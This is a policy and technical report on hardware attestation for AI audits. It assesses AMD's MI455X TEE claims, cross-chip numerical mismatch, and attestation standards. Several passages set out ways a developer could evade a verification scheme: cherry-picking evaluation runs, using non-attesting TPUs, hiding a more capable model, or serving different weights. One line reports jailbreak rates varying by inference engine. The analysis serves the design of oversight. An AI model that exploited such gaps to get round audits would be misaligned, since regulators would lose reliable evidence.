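SEV-TIO may not apply to the MI455X in this form, because the GPU connects to its CPU over Infinity Fabric, AMD's own interconnect. TDISP is a chapter of the PCI Express (PCIe) specification, according to LWN, a Linux news site, and AMD's description of SEV-TIO covers only the encryption of PCIe links. AMD describes the GPU's PCIe interfaces as connections for network cards.

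The white paper doesn't explain how the GPU protects its Infinity Fabric link to the CPU or how an outsider could confirm that protection. It doesn't mention SEV-TIO or TDISP either. The phrase "Trusted I/O" suggests that AMD intends the GPU to work with SEV-TIO, but this is an inference from the name.

Proving the GPU's identity over this link is probably easier than encrypting the data, because SPDM can run over many kinds of connection and the GPU could send its certificates and measurements over Infinity Fabric. Encryption requires hardware at both ends. With PCIe, only the CPU's port and the device hold the keys, which also protects against a physical probe on the link. AMD describes a cryptographic unit for the links between GPUs but none for the link to the CPU.

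Infinity Fabric also lets the CPU read the GPU's memory directly and keep copies in its own caches. Under SEV-SNP, the CPU keeps a table of who owns each page of memory and checks accesses against it. SEV-TIO extends these checks to a device's registers. AMD doesn't describe how these checks apply to GPU memory that the CPU can reach over Infinity Fabric. Without an equivalent check, a hostile host might be able to read or replace the weights.

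AMD could handle this by running TDISP over Infinity Fabric and adding its own encryption. It could also encrypt data in software and pass it through staging buffers, as NVIDIA does on the H100, since this works over any link. Or it could leave the link unencrypted because both chips sit in the same tray, which would expose the link to a developer with a probe.

The older MI350X connects to its CPU over PCIe, but AMD doesn't list a TEE for it. So AMD hasn't described either generation as having both a TEE and a link that the published SEV-TIO procedure clearly covers.

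### Is there a service that customers can use?

Customers can't use SEV-TIO hardware until Linux supports it, both on the host and inside the virtual machine. Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell also needs software support before customers can use it.

The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'* added a driver to version 6.19 for PCIe link encryption, the first part of SEV-TIO, but only "skeleton support" for binding a device to a virtual machine. On 25 February 2026, Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM* proposed AMD's next set of changes, which let a virtual machine lock and accept a device. He lists two later phases: secure access to memory and registers, then attestation with certificates and measurements.

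An auditor would need that last phase most. Later kernel versions may include it, since the February proposal only shows how far the work had got by then. Kardashevskiy mentions his test devices but doesn't name them, so the proposal isn't evidence that SEV-TIO works with an Instinct GPU.

The GPU also needs its own software. AMD's is ROCm, which includes the libraries that AI programs use to run on its chips. AMD (2026) reported in its third-quarter results that it had released ROCm 10. In the white paper, AMD explains how ROCm uses the MI455X's faster arithmetic, memory and networking, but doesn't connect ROCm with the TEE. There is no publicly known support for the TEE in ROCm or in amdgpu, the Linux driver for AMD GPUs.

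The white paper also omits most of what an outsider would need to rely on the feature:

- It gives no source for the GPU's certificates or for reference values for its firmware.
- It names no verifier that can check the evidence.
- It names no cloud provider that sells access to the GPU's TEE.
- It gives no figure for the slowdown. AMD claims that the GPU links remain fast when encrypted, but its performance figures are theoretical peaks.
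- It cites no independent security test.

The white paper doesn't include these, though AMD or its partners may have published some of them elsewhere. A regulator couldn't accept evidence from an MI455X without the first two, and would be unwise to rely on the chip without the last.

It is also unclear who would publish the reference values. AMD calls Helios a reference design, which other manufacturers use to build racks under their own brands. AMD could publish values for the GPU's firmware, but the manufacturers might control other firmware in the rack. An auditor might then need to collect values from several companies and track which manufacturer's rack a developer used.

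### What has shipped

The MI455X has moved quickly from launch to use. On 23 July 2026, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that Helios was in full production and would begin shipping at the end of the third quarter (The Straits Times, *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*). By 3 November, AMD had reported that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle were running models and other workloads on the first Helios racks. Observer's *Lisa Su Is Giving AMD’s Biggest A.I. Customers a Stake* (2026) reports that these customers haven't completed their full deployments.

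AMD's announcement shows that the chips work, but not that anyone runs them in confidential mode. Developers have begun to run models on hardware whose attestation outsiders have no documented way to check. AMD could still make these racks useful for audits by adding the missing software later, if the hardware works as AMD claims.

AMD launched the MI430X alongside the MI455X but expects it to become available only in 2027. The MI430X is meant for scientific computing and government-backed AI projects, and three planned supercomputers in the United States and Europe will use it, so it is less important than the MI455X for verifying frontier developers. In its launch announcement, AMD says the whole MI400 series has secure boot, encrypted GPU links and "hardware-based protections". The detailed claims about a TEE are about the MI455X, so it isn't clear that the MI430X has one.

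### The six tests, by generation

AMD's strongest claim, on test 3, is encryption across 72 GPUs. That would cover a much larger machine than the eight-GPU Blackwell systems that outside teams have tested. AMD's white paper omits too much to support a pass for the MI455X on tests 2 and 5.

| Test | MI300 series | MI350 series | MI455X | MI430X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory isolation | Not established | Between tenants; no TEE listed | TEE claimed; mechanism not described | "Hardware-based protections" claimed; no details |
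| 2. Host link | Not established | PCIe; no protection listed | Infinity Fabric; protection not described | Not established |
| 3. Scale-up links | Not established | "Link security" claimed, but not defined | Optional AES-256-GCM encryption claimed for up to 72 GPUs | Encryption claimed |
| 4. Hardware-rooted signature | Not established | DICE identity and attestation claimed | Silicon root of trust with SPDM claimed | Not established |
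| 5. Checks by an outsider | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| 6. On sale and tested | Chip on sale; security tests not established | Chip on sale; security tests not established | In use by November 2026; a usable TEE and security tests not established | Expected in 2027 |

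## What would a verification scheme built on NVIDIA hardware miss?

A scheme built on NVIDIA hardware could prove that a particular model got a particular score, but it wouldn't show whether customers receive the same model, how the developer trained it, or what else the developer runs. Because the burden would depend on the type of chip, the scheme could also influence which chips developers use.

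The scheme would run Schnabl and colleagues' protocol on GPUs instead of CPUs. The developer would load its model into a confidential virtual machine and run an approved evaluation there, then hand over a signed record linking the score to hashes of the model and the test. The virtual machine could have up to eight Blackwell GPUs, the largest configuration outside teams have tested.

The CPU prototype cost 21.7 times as much as ordinary GPU inference, and Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU version to reduce that to about five times. That estimate now looks high, because the later tests on Blackwell found much smaller losses. Cost is therefore unlikely to prevent the scheme's use, but the gaps below would remain even if every part worked as designed.

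### Deployment: the tested copy and the served copies

The record covers only the copy of the model in the test machine. Customers use other copies, many of which run on chips that can't give an auditor comparable evidence. TPUs, Trainium and AMD GPUs supplied roughly 31 to 42% of the computing power of five frontier developers at the end of 2025.

A dishonest developer could serve a different model on those chips. Even if the developer is honest and serves the right weights, the model customers get could behave differently. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how this happened with Claude, which Anthropic serves on Trainium, NVIDIA GPUs and TPUs. Anthropic aims for the same quality on all three, but three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

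One fault came from Anthropic's routing software and had nothing to do with the type of chip. From 5 August, the software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

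The other two faults arose on TPUs. On 25 August Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its TPU servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some got obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

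The remaining fault came from a compiler, the software that translates a model's code into instructions for the chip. Claude calculates the probability of each possible next token in a 16-bit number format. Part of the TPU works natively in 32 bits, so the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. As a result, different steps sometimes identified different tokens as the most probable, and the token that was actually most probable was dropped. Anthropic had noticed the dropped tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround.

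In late August 2025 Anthropic fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug. Anthropic's TPU code used a faster, approximate method to find the most probable tokens. With certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chip handles together), this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared also depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it also affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 traffic.

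An audit on NVIDIA GPUs during those weeks could have accurately recorded a model working correctly while TPU customers got corrupted answers. A hash of the weights wouldn't have revealed the problem, because both TPU faults came from the software around the weights. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation too, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

The postmortem is good evidence that identical weights can behave differently on different chips, but it gives no percentages for the TPU faults and doesn't report any effect on safety behaviour.

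### Why chips disagree without a bug

Chips can also disagree when everything works correctly, because computers round numbers and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, illustrate this with BF16, a common 16-bit format. Just above 1, BF16 can only represent numbers in steps of 0.0078125. Suppose a chip has to add 1, half a step, and slightly more than half a step (0.504):

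- If it adds the half step first, the result lies exactly between two representable numbers, and the rule for ties sends it back to 1. Adding 0.504 of a step then rounds up to 1.0078125.
- If it adds 0.504 of a step first, the result rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding the half step produces another tie, which the rule sends up to 1.015625.

A large model does billions of such additions, and NVIDIA's and AMD's chips group them differently inside their matrix instructions. In a test of one matrix multiplication, Fuadi and colleagues found that more than 90% of the results differed between an NVIDIA A100 and an AMD MI210. When they made both chips add the products one at a time in the same order, all 15,552 results matched.

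They then ran four small open models on both chips. Only 6 to 14% of the logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token, were identical to the last bit. The share of complete responses that matched ranged from 93.5% for Jais, whose responses averaged 12.5 tokens, to under 1% for Qwen1.5-MoE. Longer responses have more chances to diverge, and one changed token can alter everything after it.

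Different wording doesn't always change a score. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that replacing "the" with "that" may leave an answer just as correct. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the largest accuracy gap between hardware platforms averaged 0.82 percentage points across models, less than the effect of changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. One large model made up answers in 24.0% of cases on one NVIDIA H200 server and 21.6% on another, a difference almost as large as the one between platforms.

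Other tests found larger effects. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a study in which accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% with the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. That study used only NVIDIA hardware, so requiring everyone to test on NVIDIA wouldn't remove the variation. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared five accelerators on more than 100,000 variants of real models and found that over 5% of outputs differed on the newer platforms from Apple and Huawei.

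The inference engine, the software that runs a trained model, may matter as much as the chip. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran the same weights on six engines. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training) varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines, but Llama 3.1 8B consistently resisted them on every engine.

These results suggest that changing chips usually moves the average score on a large test by about a point, which an auditor could allow for. The risk is greater when a test has few questions or measures rare failures, because a handful of changed answers could change the result. None of these studies compared a frontier model's safety results across NVIDIA GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, so the size of the gap for such models is uncertain.

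### Training: runs on other chips leave no evidence

The scheme starts from finished weights, so it doesn't show how much computing power or what data the developer used to train the model, which a regulator may also want to know. NVIDIA's attestation could in principle cover training too, although independent tests haven't gone beyond eight GPUs. The TPUs on sale in November 2026 give customers no attestation.

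A verification scheme built on NVIDIA hardware could miss large amounts of training on Google's TPU 8t. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* puts the computing power of a 9,600-chip pod at 121 exaflops, or 121 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* specifies that this figure is for FP4, a 4-bit format.

Suppose a developer trains in FP8, an 8-bit format. Google's announcements give no FP8 figure for the chip, but Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) explain in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that FP4 doubles the throughput of its matrix units. We therefore infer that the pod's peak speed in FP8 is about half its FP4 peak, or 60.5 exaflops. Suppose also that the run achieves 40% of the pod's peak speed. Google's target of 97% "goodput" can't replace this assumption because goodput is the share of time spent on useful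 work, not the share of peak speed.

The calculation is:

- 60.5 × 10¹⁸ × 0.40 = 2.42 × 10¹⁹ operations per second
- 2.42 × 10¹⁹ × 86,400 seconds = 2.09 × 10²⁴ operations per day
- 10²⁵ ÷ (2.09 × 10²⁴) = 4.8 days
- 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2.09 × 10²⁴) = 239 days

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above the smaller total, 10²⁵ operations. One pod could reach that total in less than a week. The larger total would take one pod about eight months, but a developer could use several. Google's network can link more than 134,000 of these chips, or about 14 pods, which would cut the time to roughly 17 days if speed rose in proportion to the number of chips.

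The results depend on the number format and the chip. The table assumes one pod at 40% of peak speed throughout.

| Chip and format | Days for 10²⁵ operations | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t, FP4 | 2.4 | 120 |
| TPU 8t, FP8 | 4.8 | 239 |
| TPU 8t, 16-bit, if half as fast as FP8 | 9.6 | 478 |
| Ironwood, if its published figure is for FP8 | 6.8 | 340 |

Unlike the 8t, Ironwood is already on sale. Google Cloud rates an Ironwood pod at 42.5 exaflops without specifying the number format. Even if the true speed were half that, a pod would perform 10²⁵ operations in two weeks.

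An auditor might try to check a training run by repeating part of it on NVIDIA GPUs, but rounding differences would interfere with the comparison. Fuadi and colleagues trained small "student" models to imitate a larger "teacher" and changed only the hardware that ran the teacher. The students trained with the AMD and NVIDIA teachers gave different answers to 431 questions (3.1%). Repeating the training with the NVIDIA teacher produced an identical student.

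A rerun on a different vendor's chip would match the original only approximately, so the auditor would have to decide how much difference to accept. A dishonest developer could hide a small change within that margin.

### Completeness: attestation can't show that nothing else ran

Attestation proves what a machine ran, but not that the developer ran nothing else. A developer can hide a run without forging anything by using a machine that produces no record. This is possible with NVIDIA GPUs too, because an operator can leave confidential mode off. None of the six security goals that Schnabl and colleagues set for their protocol covers activity outside it.

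A developer could run an evaluation many times and hand over only the best result, with a genuine record of that run. If scores vary by chance between runs and a model passes 30% of the time, it has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of passing at least once in ten independent runs.

An auditor can prevent this by counting the machines that receive its questions, but only if the questions are secret. If they are public, the developer can test the model on them using TPUs as often as it likes, adjust the model, and then produce one signed record.

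A developer could also leave out a whole model by submitting a fairly harmless one for evaluation and keeping a more capable one for internal use. To rule this out, an auditor would need a list of every accelerator the developer can use and an account of what each one did. Chips that sign evidence could supply part of that account, but it would omit whatever share of the fleet doesn't sign.

Rental records from cloud companies could help complete the list, but they wouldn't show which model a machine was running. They also won't include every TPU, because Google now lets customers install TPUs in their own data centres, according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026).

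### Incentives: who bears the burden

If a regulator writes a rule that applies only to chips that can attest, only developers that use NVIDIA GPUs have to comply. A developer that also uses other chips would then have an incentive to move sensitive work to them. Anthropic already runs Claude on several chip families, so this might not take much new engineering.

If every frontier developer has to produce an NVIDIA record, those that rely on other chips would have to buy or rent NVIDIA GPUs and maintain a version of their model that runs on them. NVIDIA would gain customers because of the rule, and Google would depend on a competitor's hardware and signature for evidence about Gemini.

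The slowdown from confidential computing is probably too small by itself to make developers move much work off NVIDIA hardware. It is well below the cost advantage that analysts already estimate for TPUs, and developers have signed chip contracts that last for years. But a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny would only need to move the few runs that an auditor would most want to see.

These are predictions based on costs, not observed effects. A rule that favours NVIDIA could also give Google, AWS and AMD a commercial reason to make their own chips easier to verify.

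### What an auditor could sign for a mixed fleet

A hypothetical developer has computing capacity that is 40% NVIDIA, 35% TPU and 25% Trainium. The developer trains its model on TPUs, serves it from all three chip families, and runs the approved evaluation on eight NVIDIA GPUs. The table lists statements a regulator might want and whether an auditor could sign each one under the NVIDIA scheme.

| Statement | Could the auditor sign it? | Reason |
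|---|---|---|
| "The model file with hash H scored S on evaluation E, on genuine NVIDIA GPUs with approved firmware." | Yes | The signed evidence supports it, if the auditor trusts NVIDIA and the CPU maker and accepts the risk of physical tampering |
| "I released my questions to three test machines and received three results." | Yes | The auditor's own log shows this |
| "This answer to a customer came from the file with hash H." | Only if an attested NVIDIA server produced it | The server can check the hash and sign the answer |
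| "Every customer receives the model I tested." | No | TPUs and Trainium provide 60% of the capacity and produce no evidence under the scheme |
| "The model behaves the same on TPUs and Trainium as it did in the test." | No | The auditor tested it only on NVIDIA GPUs |
| "The developer used fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train this model." | No | Training took place on TPUs |
| "The developer has no more capable model." | No | No record covers the developer's other work |
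| "I have verified 40% of this developer's computing." | No | The evaluation used only eight GPUs |

The mistake in the last row would be easy to make. If this developer had 500,000 accelerators, a test on eight of them would cover 0.0016% of the fleet. The scheme could reach 40% only if every workload on the developer's NVIDIA GPUs ran in attested form. Even then, the auditor would depend on the developer's own inventory for the 40% figure.

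An auditor who accepted AWS's signature could add a statement about the software on Trainium2 machines. It would be weaker because it wouldn't cover the chip, and it would require a second set of checks beyond the NVIDIA scheme.

### Can developers move their models to NVIDIA machines for testing?

Defenders of an NVIDIA scheme can reply that it doesn't matter where a model normally runs, because the developer can copy the weights to an NVIDIA machine for the test. This works well for a developer that already serves its model on NVIDIA GPUs, as Anthropic does. Google also has NVIDIA hardware and, according to heise online, is among the first customers for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems.

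The reply is weaker if the developer's software works only on other chips, because the developer then has to port the model by adapting its code to run on NVIDIA GPUs. The best recent figures on porting are for the opposite direction, from NVIDIA GPUs to TPUs. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026), an AI coding agent ported ten small research projects. The agent cost between $2 and $23 per project, took a median of just under two hours, and needed human help 2.4 times on average.

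Eight of the ten projects kept their main result, although three of those had failed to reproduce their published result on the GPU as well. Among the nine that ran to completion, the median difference between the GPU and TPU results was 0.43%, and the largest was 3.43%.

These costs are a poor guide to what porting a frontier model would cost. The study was limited to experiments that fit on a single chip with 16 gigabytes of memory, whereas Anthropic splits its models across tens of chips or more. A large developer would also have to rewrite routines tuned for one kind of chip and maintain both versions.

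The way the ports failed is more relevant to an audit. Of 70 attempts, 53 failed, 26 of them without an error message. In a separate case study, the agent moved a training job to four TPU chips and reported success, but accuracy had fallen from 86.53% to 84.89%. The same job on one TPU chip reached 86.54%. Sun and colleagues say the probable cause was an old software library that limited the size of each chip's update before averaging them, rather than after.

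That error can't occur in an evaluation, which doesn't update the weights. But other silent errors could make the NVIDIA copy less capable than the one customers use, so it would look safer in a test for dangerous capabilities. The developer would have little reason to look for such errors in a copy it used only for audits.

An auditor could guard against this by comparing the two versions on the same inputs. Fuadi and colleagues show that the probabilities behind the answers can change while accuracy stays almost the same, so comparing accuracy alone isn't enough. They also found that 98.4% of one model's responses became identical on NVIDIA and AMD chips when both calculated in 32 bits. A developer could use a slow, high-precision run like this to show that two versions implement the same model, but the TPU's results would reach the auditor without a signature, and the run wouldn't test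 the settings that customers get.

A model that doesn't fit on eight GPUs exceeds the configurations that outsiders have tested. The developer might therefore compress it, and the compressed copy could understate what the full model can do. When Schnabl and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits per weight, it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on a GPU. Its rate of toxic answers hardly changed (2.4% compared with 2.6%). They attribute the accuracy gap to both precision and the amount of text the model could take in, so compression may not explain all of it.

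### Can a hash link the tested weights to the served weights?

A hash can link the two copies if the serving machine can prove that it checked the hash. An attested NVIDIA server can prove this, and a Trainium2 machine can prove it in part if the auditor trusts AWS. A customer's TPU machine has no documented way to prove it, so the developer could publish the right hash and load a different file.

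Honest developers could also end up with hashes that don't match, because they may store the weights in a different format for each kind of chip, and any change to the file changes the hash. The attested step that Schnabl and colleagues use for compression could solve this, because a TEE could also convert the weights for the TPU and sign a statement that links the two hashes. The scheme would still need proof that the TPU had loaded the converted weights.

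The hash would also have to cover more than the weights. If it included the compiler, the sampling code and the configuration, it would have shown that Anthropic's TPU servers ran different software from the tested machine, but not that the software was faulty. Developers change serving software often, so the auditor would need a rule for deciding which changes require a new test.

### Does partial coverage still have value?

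Even with partial coverage, the NVIDIA scheme would make it much harder for a developer to invent a score or test a different model from the one it names. A dishonest developer would have to mislead the auditor about something else, such as which model it serves. The signed hash would remain in a public log, where a later investigator or whistleblower could compare it with the model file on the developer's servers. Schnabl and colleagues add that their system would also prevent honest mistakes, such as mixing up the results of two audits.

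A test on NVIDIA GPUs is reasonable evidence of a model's capabilities on other chips too. For example, whether a model knows how to carry out a cyberattack depends mainly on its weights, and the evidence on average scores suggests that a correctly ported model would get a similar result on another chip. If customers never use the tested machine, the test is much weaker evidence of whether they can get the model to help with an attack, because that also depends on filters, system instructions and serving software.

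Partial coverage can do harm if people take "verified" to describe the whole company. An auditor can reduce this risk by stating which file, machines and dates the record covers, and what share of customer traffic is handled by servers that attest. That share could approach 100% for a developer that relies on NVIDIA, as SpaceXAI does, but could be close to zero for Google.

Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on several vendors' confidential computing systems, so that people can choose which signature to trust. This would reduce dependence on NVIDIA but increase the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one system could expose the model and the test questions.

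## How far do vendor-neutral attestation standards reach?

Published standards would let an auditor use the same code across several vendors' chips to ask a device for evidence, check signatures and report the result. The auditor would still need each vendor's certificates and reference values, and extra code to interpret each vendor's measurements. Standards also can't make the signer independent of the company under audit, which is the harder problem for chips from Google and AWS.

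### What each standard does

DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) gives a chip an identity that depends on its firmware. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry body, publishes it as a family of specifications. The chip contains a secret that only its hardware can read. At start-up, the hardware hashes the first stage of firmware, mixes the hash with the secret, and gives the result to that stage as a new secret. Each stage does the same for the next. If anyone changes a stage, every later secret changes, along with the keys derived from it, so altered firmware can't sign with the approved version's key.

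Certificates record the hashes. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how this works on BlueField-3, a network processor. One certificate covers the hardware settings and the first replaceable firmware, and another covers the firmware in normal use. But BlueField-3 follows a draft of a TCG specification and stores these hashes under an identifier that TCG's registry reserves for a different field. A verifier that follows the registry would misread them unless it had a special case for this product.

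SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) is the protocol a verifier uses to request signed measurements from a device. The two agree on a version and algorithms, and the device sends its certificates. The verifier then sends a nonce, and the device returns signed measurements. SPDM can also set up an encrypted session. According to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025), it is meant to work over any kind of connection.

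SPDM is a mature standard maintained by DMTF, an industry association. The latest publicly documented version, 1.4.0, appeared in May 2025 as DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). In February 2026 the specifications also became an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). DMTF's open-source code, *libspdm*, supports every version from 1.0 to 1.4. Products adopt new versions more slowly. In December 2025, for example, NVIDIA (2025) still documented version 1.1 for its network devices.

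PCIe link encryption protects data between a CPU and a device, and TDISP sets the rules for admitting that device to a confidential virtual machine. AMD says TDISP requires the device to isolate the virtual machine's data and work from the host's software. PCI-SIG, the group that maintains PCIe, had ratified TDISP by 2023. TDISP needs support from the CPU, such as AMD's SEV-TIO. It also doesn't clearly cover GPUs that connect to their CPU over a link other than PCIe, as the MI455X does.

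The IETF's RATS architecture, published in 2023 as RFC 9334, defines the roles of attester, verifier and relying party. Two data formats go with it. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT), published in 2025 as RFC 9711, is a signed list of statements about a device, such as its model and whether debugging is off. A CoRIM file contains a manufacturer's reference values. CoRIM was still a draft in April 2025, and files written for an earlier draft needed editing before current tools could read them.

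Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip designers can build into a CPU, a GPU or a storage drive. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA started the project in 2022, according to Microsoft. The project publishes a specification, circuit design and firmware (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). CHIPS Alliance (2024) dates version 1.0 of the specification to March 2024 and version 2.0 to July 2025. Version 2.1 of the circuit design followed in October 2025 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025), and engineers were preparing talks on 2.2 in August 2026.

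Caliptra could address one of Gu and colleagues' complaints about the H100, that its security firmware is closed. An outsider can read Caliptra's code to see how it derives keys and signs measurements, but can't tell from the code whether a factory built that design unchanged. The rest of a GPU's firmware can also remain closed.

### Encryption between accelerators

A model that runs on many chips also needs protection on the scale-up links between them. UALink is an open standard for these links. According to *Securing UALink* by Synopsys, which sells UALink designs to chip companies, the standard's developers first left security to other layers of the system, but added a framework called UALinkSec in drafts 0.7 to 0.97. The UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 White Paper* (2025) lists end-to-end encryption and authentication among the features of version 1.0, which connects up to about 1,000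 devices in one to four racks.

Shukla (2026), in *Four Ways UALink 2.0 Advances AI Scale Up*, explains that UALink 1.0 gave basic protection but didn't fully address several customers sharing the same links. Version 2.0 groups one customer's accelerators into a "virtual pod" with its own encryption keys, which the system can replace during a long training run.

Version 2.0 also lets the switches do some of the arithmetic needed to combine accelerators' results, a regular step in training. The switch decrypts the data, combines it and encrypts the result. This reduces traffic, but an auditor now needs evidence that the switches are genuine and run approved firmware. The specification defines how to authenticate them.

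Shukla describes integrity protection in version 2.0 as optional. An auditor would need proof that it was on, because encryption alone might keep an operator from reading intermediate results but not from altering them. The auditor would also want evidence about the pod controller, which divides the accelerators into virtual pods. NVIDIA's Fabric Manager has a similar job on the B300, and Yin and Wang found that a tenant can't verify it there.

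Of the four vendors, only AMD uses UALink, while NVIDIA, Google and AWS use their own links. AMD's MI455X uses UALink over Ethernet, but AMD says the links carry its Infinity Fabric protocol. An auditor therefore can't assume that the MI455X manages its keys as UALink 2.0 specifies.

### One verifier, two GPUs

Suppose an auditor has a working verifier for NVIDIA's H100 and wants to extend it to AMD's MI455X. The table compares the two chips at each of the check's eight steps.

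| Step | NVIDIA H100 | AMD MI455X | What the auditor can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Create a nonce | Random number | Random number | All of it |
| 2. Request measurements | SPDM, through NVIDIA's library and driver | SPDM claimed; route for outsiders not established | The SPDM rules, but not the software that reaches the GPU |
| 3. Get the certificates | Chain ends at NVIDIA's root | Source not established | Code that reads certificates |
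| 4. Check for revocation | NVIDIA's online service | Not established | The query format, if AMD supports it |
| 5. Check the signature | Public-key cryptography | Public-key cryptography | Nearly all of it |
| 6. Compare with reference values | NVIDIA's published files | Not established | The comparison, if the formats match |
| 7. Report the result | Token with many NVIDIA fields | Not established | The token format and a few general fields |
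| 8. Check the CPU's evidence | Intel or AMD certificates | AMD certificates | All of it for the same type of CPU |

In step 2, the verifier has to go through NVIDIA's software even though SPDM is an open protocol. According to *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, an NVIDIA library passes the request to the driver, which uses SPDM to get signed measurements from a processor on the GPU.

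The same thread shows why step 8 is necessary. A user compiled and loaded a modified kernel driver, and was surprised when the GPU still passed NVIDIA's check. A reply explained that the GPU signs measurements of its fuses, its built-in firmware and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. NVIDIA's attestation doesn't directly check the driver, which runs on the CPU. The driver shares the keys for the encrypted session with the GPU, so a malicious driver could leak or alter data even if the GPU's evidence was genuine. The CPU's measurement of the software image has to rule out such a driver.

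Step 6 requires the most vendor-specific work. NVIDIA provides reference values through a public service. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* reported in April 2025 that only one product in the service, the ConnectX-7 network card, used CoRIM, while the GPUs used SWID, an older format for identifying software.

The ConnectX-7 file also departed from CoRIM's intended design. It named NVIDIA as the vendor but didn't identify the product, so a program needed extra information to find the values for a particular card. The first of the file's five measurements was undocumented for the ConnectX-7. NVIDIA's later documentation also describes CoRIM files for ConnectX-9 (*Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*). The format has therefore spread among NVIDIA's network cards, but this isn't evidence that its GPUs have switched to it.

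AMD's other products already have several of the missing attestation components. IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* describes a public service that supplies certificates for EPYC CPUs, with each certificate tied to one physical chip and its firmware. AMD's *SPDM Attestation* documents SPDM measurements and CoRIM reference values for the Alveo MA35D, a video-processing card. AMD could probably build the equivalent for Instinct GPUs without waiting for a new standard, but public documents don't show that it has.

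Step 7 is partly vendor-neutral. In a sample token from Intel (2026), each NVIDIA GPU has 30 top-level fields. Eight have general names, such as the nonce and the hardware model, and the other 22 have names that begin with "x-nvidia". According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, one of the general fields shows whether the whole comparison with the reference values passed or failed. A vendor-neutral program could rely on that field, but an auditor who wanted to know which firmware passed, or why a check failed, would have to interpret the NVIDIA-specific fields.

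### Which standards the accelerators use

Companies often support a standard in one product line but not in another. The table separates accelerators from other devices and lists only what public documents establish.

| Company | In accelerators | In CPUs, network devices and other products |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | SPDM on Hopper GPUs; EAT-style tokens for Hopper and Blackwell | SPDM on ConnectX-7 to ConnectX-9, BlueField-3 and the NVLink 6 chip; DICE and CoRIM on some network devices |
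| AMD | DICE on the MI350 series; SPDM on the MI455X, which also has "Trusted I/O" and UALink over Ethernet | TDISP through SEV-TIO on EPYC CPUs; SPDM and CoRIM on the Alveo MA35D |
| Google | None established for TPUs | Titan root of trust in servers; founding member of Caliptra |
| AWS | None established for Trainium | NitroTPM, a virtual version of a standard component, for whole instances |

NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the NVLink 6 chip as supporting SPDM. That support could let an auditor check the chip's firmware, but it wouldn't necessarily show how software had set the routes between GPUs.

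A vendor's membership of the Caliptra project is weak evidence about any particular accelerator. Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* (2024) reported that chips with Caliptra would start to appear in 2026. AMD cites SPDM but not Caliptra in its account of the MI455X's root of trust. Google helps govern Caliptra, and one of its engineers is among the speakers on a new standard for device identity, but an auditor can't learn from either fact what a TPU can sign.

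### What no format supplies

An EAT token can carry a hash of a model, but a trusted program has to calculate that hash. None of these standards calculates it or identifies the right evaluation code. NVIDIA's configuration template makes the model provider and the owner of the confidential virtual machine platform responsible for the guest image. In an audit, the model provider is the company being examined. Tools that trace a model to its origins could help, but RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* warned that one of them, AICert, was unfinished and unsuitable for production as of August 2025.

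Vendor-neutral attestation also falls short at large scale. Intel's verification service accepts at most eight GPUs per request. If it supported TPUs with the same limit, verifying a 9,600-chip TPU 8t pod would take 1,200 requests. The auditor would still have to show that the chips in those separate results were all working on the same job, with no undeclared chip among them. UALink's limit of about 1,000 devices is also far below the pod's size.

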